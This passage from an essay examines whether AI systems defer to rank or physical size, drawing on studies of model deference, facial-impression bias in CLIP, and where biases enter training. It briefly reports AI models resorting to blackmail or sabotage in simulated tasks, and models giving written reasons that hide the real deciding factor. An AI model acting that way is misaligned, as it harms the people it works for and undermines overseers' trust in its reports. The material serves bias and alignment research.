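The prompt shouldn't give the model a role or say whose judgment takes precedence, since either would bring back the problem in Barkett's experiment. If the model gives the professor and the trainee the same chance of being right but switches more often for the professor, it can't be switching because it infers that the professor is more likely to be right. If it gives the trainee a lower chance despite the identical record, its estimate of who is right is already biased.

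The track record has to be long because a title is still useful evidence when the record is short. Suppose the model expects 80% accuracy from professors and 55% from trainees, and gives each expectation as much weight as ten earlier answers. After a professor and a trainee have each answered 8 of 10 questions correctly, the model should expect 80% accuracy from the professor and 67.5% from the trainee. After each has answered 800 of 1,000 correctly, the gap shrinks to a quarter of a percentage point, so any substantial difference in deference would have to come from something other than expected accuracy.

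### From rank to size

In people, a large body is mainly a sign of dominance, but most of these experiments concern prestige. A physician who favours option B can't punish the model for choosing C, so the studies by Mammen and colleagues and by Bajaj and Tiganj isolate something close to prestige. Barkett's "senior expert and team leader" combines both kinds of rank. So does the principal in the study by Vijjini and colleagues, because a principal may know more than a teacher and can also punish the teacher.

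Choi and colleagues come closest to comparing prestige and dominance in one experiment, and they found that expertise and respect had more influence than formal position. But a judge's or foreman's authority isn't the same as the power to frighten people. Their categories come from a theory by the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven that also includes coercive power, which the experiment left out. How they sorted roles is also debatable, since they listed "supervisor" under personal respect, although supervisors usually have formal authority. The orders from superiors in YS's scenarios are closer to dominance, and there a stronger authority had no consistent effect. There is therefore much better evidence that models defer to prestige than that they defer to dominance.

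Neither case would show that models respond to physical size. A model can infer from someone's title what they are likely to know or have the right to decide, but not from their height. Developers also have reasons to train models to respect good sources and follow legitimate instructions, but no reason to train them to obey people because they are tall.

Kumar and Chopra found one pattern of internal activity linked to endorsements from sources and another linked to endorsements from users. When they removed the source pattern from Qwen3.5, the model followed wrong sources 70 points less often but wrong users only 17 points less often. Removing the user pattern reduced how often it followed wrong sources by 11 points and wrong users by 42. Deference to sources and deference to users therefore seem partly separate, even when both endorse the same answer. This is another reason not to assume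 that a model that defers to a job title will also defer to someone physically imposing.

A model might guess that the taller of two visitors is the director and defer to him because of his supposed rank, not his size itself. Researchers could test this by comparing how the model treats the visitors without badges and with legible badges that both read "trainee". If the taller man gets better treatment only without the badges, the model was using his height to guess his rank. If he still gets better treatment with the badges, his height has an effect that rank doesn't explain.

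## Would the bias survive larger models and further training?

A size bias learned from human data would probably survive larger models and further training unless developers trained against it. No study has tracked such a bias as models grew, so this conclusion relies on research on impressions of faces, reasoning errors and social stereotypes.

### Face impressions in 43 models

The most detailed evidence on scale concerns CLIP, a model that places pictures and sentences in one shared space. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) compared 43 versions of CLIP from three families. OpenAI trained nine of them on 400 million captioned images from the web. To study the effects of scale, another team trained 29 models, each on 80 million, 407 million or 2.32 billion captioned images. The remaining five,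 called FaceCLIP, were OpenAI models with extra training on 20 million pictures of faces.

At least 30 people had rated each of 1,004 computer-generated faces on 34 attributes, from age and hair colour to how trustworthy or dominant the person looked. For each attribute, the researchers calculated how much better a face fitted one description ("a photo of someone who is outgoing") than the opposite one ("a photo of someone who is shy"), then correlated these scores with the human ratings.

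Agreement among people about an attribute was the best predictor of how closely models matched the human ratings, with correlations between the two of .72 to .76 in all model families. Larger training sets also made impressions more human-like, but the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, had no detectable effect. The table gives average correlations with the human ratings for some of the attributes.

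| Attribute | 80 million images | 407 million images | 2.32 billion images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | .76 | .86 | .88 |
| Weight | .63 | .69 | .68 |
| Smart | .25 | .45 | .42 |
| Trustworthy | −.06 | .04 | .36 |
| Dominant | .00 | .06 | .11 |

A model could recognise a happy face with the smallest set, but impressions of trustworthiness, which nobody can really see in a face, became human-like only with the largest.

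A model would need more data to learn a weak bias. Suppose caption writers call 12% of heavy-jawed men "boss" and 10% of other men. With 100 captions for each kind of face, chance typically shifts the difference by more than 4 percentage points, which hides the 2-point gap. With 10,000 captions for each, chance shifts it by less than half a point. A model that fits the larger set well will reproduce the gap, so a better fit to human data can mean a stronger bias. It should also copy the exceptions to the bias more exactly.

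Wolfe and colleagues show that more training data can strengthen subtle impressions of people, but not that it strengthened impressions of dominance. Even with the largest training set, dominance ranked 30th of the 34 attributes, and the differences between dataset sizes could easily be chance. However, one model reached a correlation of .47, and ChatGPT later did well at picking the more dominant of two faces in Kramer's easier test.

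The study also covered image generators that use CLIP to interpret text. One of them, Stable Diffusion XL-Turbo, produced pictures of White people that scored as more dominant, privileged and electable than its pictures of Black people. This looks more like an association between race and rank than the stereotype of the dangerous Black man that Wilson and colleagues found in people.

### Finding the stage at which a bias enters

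If a finished door system rates tall men as greater risks, its developers need to know which stage of training to change. They could give the same height test to the pretrained model, to the model after it has learned from example answers, and to the model after training on ratings or rewards. They could then repeat the test with the night guard's instructions added. The stage at which tall and short visitors first get different ratings is probably the source of the bias.

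Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) show in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* that this method can lead researchers to attribute a bias to the wrong stage of training. They studied 32 biases in reasoning and judgment, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an answer toward itself. To test for anchoring, they asked a model what share of a resource to allocate, with and without first asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The difference between its answers gave a bias score from −1 to 1.

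The researchers used two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had published the example answers used to fine-tune them. They fine-tuned each model on its own examples and on the other's, repeating each combination three times with different random settings. If the examples cause the biases, models fine-tuned on the same examples should end up with similar biases. If pretraining causes them, each model's biases should be similar whichever examples it was fine-tuned on.

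The similarity depended more on the pretrained model than on the examples. On a measure of how well groups separate, where 1 would be perfect, grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping them by examples and 0.014 for random groups. Even 0.104 is a low score, so the pretraining groups overlapped a lot.

One of the biases is judging an argument by how believable its conclusion is instead of by its logic. Before fine-tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03, so neither showed much bias. After fine-tuning on their own examples, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. When the researchers swapped the examples, most versions of OLMo still had negative scores and most versions of T5 still had positive ones. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have brought out tendencies the models already had, although the before-and-after scores alone would suggest that the examples caused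 the bias.

OLMo and T5 also differ in network design, so "pretraining" here covers everything that came before fine-tuning. To save computing power, the researchers adjusted only a small set of added parameters, which may have limited what the examples could change. But they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned by adjusting all the parameters. All these models are small by current standards, though, and reinforcement learning on the scale developers now use might change a model more than fine-tuning on example answers does.

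Training between pretraining and fine-tuning can matter too. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models at this stage on documents about their intended values. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on the documents. What a model learns from an example of polite treatment may similarly depend on what it already associates with the person in the example.

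To test where a bias about physical size comes from, researchers could pretrain two small models on separate copies of the same stories, with one copy edited so that characters react to tall and short strangers alike. Both models would then get the same post-training. If only the model trained on the unedited stories treated tall visitors differently, the bias would have come from pretraining, even if it first appeared after post-training.

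### Hidden and expressed bias

Post-training might remove a bias or merely teach a model not to show it, and it is hard to tell which from standard tests. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this problem. GPT-4 did very well on such tests. For instance, when a question about two people had no clear answer, it correctly replied 98% of the time that it lacked the information.

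The researchers then gave GPT-4 and seven other models two tests adapted from psychology. In the word association test, a model receives two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words about weddings and offices. It must write one of the names after each word. The score is:

bias = share of wedding words given to Julia + share of office words given to Ben − 1

A score of 0 means no stereotype, and 1 means every word went to the stereotypical name. If Julia gets three of seven wedding words and Ben gets six of seven office words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. Across the eight models, 19 of 21 stereotypes showed up. In one answer, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. The models also tended to give women's names more words that suggest a lack of power, such as "supporter", and men's names more words like "leader".

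In the decision test, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then decided which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. It was less biased when it judged one person at a time. For example, it said yes about 91% of the time when asked whether a female student should study science.

A door system could pass a test in the same way. If asked whether to admit the 6-foot-4 man, it might give the same answer it would give for anyone else. The bias might appear only when both men arrive together and the system has to choose which one the guard should question first.

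The word test is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the stereotype is the most obvious way to sort the words, and a model may just be predicting how people would sort them. The workshop test is closer to a judgment, although the model had to pick someone. Bai and colleagues also found that the odds of a stereotyped decision were about 2.7 times as high when GPT-4's association score was one point higher. But for this comparison GPT-4 did both tasks in the same conversation, so how it sorted the words could have influenced its decisions.

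Larger models tended to show stronger word associations, but bias in decisions was unrelated to model size. Bai and colleagues suggest that post-training may have erased some associations from the smaller models that the larger ones kept. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) describes similar results from Zhao and colleagues, in which larger models showed less open bias but more hidden bias. Larger models do not necessarily behave with more bias, since a persuader's rank affected them less in the study by Vijjini and colleagues.

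### Reasoning and unfamiliar stereotypes

Newer models often reason at length before they answer, which can reduce bias on the word test. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the test for fifteen stereotypes, with and without reasoning. The table shows the average scores.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
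|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, then o3) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Reasoning greatly reduced Claude's bias but barely changed Gemini's or Llama's. The OpenAI figures compare two different models, so differences other than reasoning may explain part of the drop in bias there.

Reasoning reduced the association between race and guilt the most, and had almost no effect on associations with skin tone or with words like "fat" and "thin". Apsel and Jones note that the words used in these tests also describe objects, as in a dark room or a thin book, so a model may not identify the task as a test of prejudice.

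Tests showed that the models had also picked up associations unrelated to social groups. For example, the word "cause" often appears near words like "damage", though people rate it as neutral, and "restore" often appears near words like "peace". Reasoning did not reduce these associations. One explanation is that post-training teaches models to avoid well-known social stereotypes, and reasoning helps them do so.

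This would make reasoning less likely to remove a size bias. The words "tall" and "short" describe buildings as well as people, and prejudice about height gets far less attention than prejudice about race. A model could reason carefully about whether a visitor's race had affected its decision without ever considering whether his height had.

### How far corrective training carries over

Developers could train against a size bias directly, but the training would have to work in situations it didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which safety training did not carry over. Nearly all of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats, and the models sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in simulated jobs that let them use tools.

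The researchers concluded that the training had left gaps, where the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AI. In one scenario, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI had a different name, so what it learned in training may have been partly tied to the character called Claude. A door system that a building's owner has named "Sentinel" might behave worse for the same reason.

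They then tried several ways to close the gap in Claude Sonnet 4:

- About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations much like the test reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%.
- Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%.
- Examples in which the AI advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma worked about as well as that larger set, with one twenty-eighth as much text.

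The advice was the least similar to the test, since the user rather than the AI faced the dilemma and the AI had no tools. The model trained on it also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. In separate experiments, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories of AIs behaving well cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, although that stage also trained the model to avoid harm.

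If a size bias behaves the same way, training on hundreds of paired descriptions of tall and short visitors might fix the model's answers to written descriptions but leave the bias in its responses to camera images. Teaching the model why height is poor evidence of a visitor's intentions would be more likely to help with both. This is a guess, because a model can recognise blackmail as wrong, while a slightly higher risk rating for a tall man is easy to miss.

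Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carried over and some didn't.

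Lindsey also warns that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. A future door system might therefore write that it called the guard because of the missing badge, when the visitor's height was the deciding factor. Researchers could still find the bias by comparing visitors who differ only in height, or by examining the model's internal activity.

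### Three ways to build future systems

How a future system treats imposing agents may depend on whether it learns mostly from imitation, from rewards for completing tasks, or from social rewards that its designers write by hand. The predictions in the table are inferences from the three views, not findings.

| Main source of behavior | If AI inherits human judgments | If shared concepts don't bring shared reactions | If strategy decides |
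|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | The bias lasts wherever later training hasn't corrected it | The system forecasts the human reaction, but shows it mainly when its character would | The system copies human habits of yielding, even when they don't pay |
| Rewards for tasks | The bias lasts where it costs little reward | The bias fades, and never appears in a system trained from scratch without a reason for it | The system yields to whoever can affect its reward |
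| Hand-designed social rewards | The bias returns if human ratings help to define the reward | The bias appears only if designers build it in, perhaps by accident | The system courts the people whose approval is worth most to it |

The first two views are hard to tell apart in systems that imitate people, because a system playing a human-like character would show many human reactions under either view. Researchers could have the system play a character who is never intimidated, such as a veteran bouncer. If it still rated the taller of two visitors as a greater risk when height carried no information about risk, that would favour inheritance.

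Training on task rewards would remove a bias only if the bias lowered the score. Suppose one visitor in ten is very tall, and the door system's bias leads to a wrong decision about one in fifty of them. That is one mistake in every 500 visits, so training would do little to correct the bias. If the system called the guard for every tall man and lost points for each needless call, the bias would probably disappear quickly.

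Researchers could test whether the bias is inherited from humans or learned from incentives by training a door system in a simulated building where small men cause most of the trouble. If only incentives matter, the system should become wary of small men as easily as it would have become wary of large ones. If it has inherited a human bias, it should learn this more slowly, and might go back to distrusting large men when it is moved to a new building.

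Developers train today's leading systems with imitation and a growing amount of reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues warn that as developers add more varied tasks, they can't assume ordinary safety training will carry over as well as it used to.

Hand-designed social rewards, like the human-like drives Byrnes is exploring, would give designers the most direct control. They could check whether the reward counts a tall man's approval for more than a short man's. But equal weights wouldn't guarantee equal treatment. Suppose an extra minute of courtesy raises the chance of a smile from 50% to 80% with a mild visitor, but only from 10% to 20% with a stern, imposing one. A system rewarded for smiles would gain three times as much by spending that minute on the mild visitor, so it might learn to neglect the imposing one.
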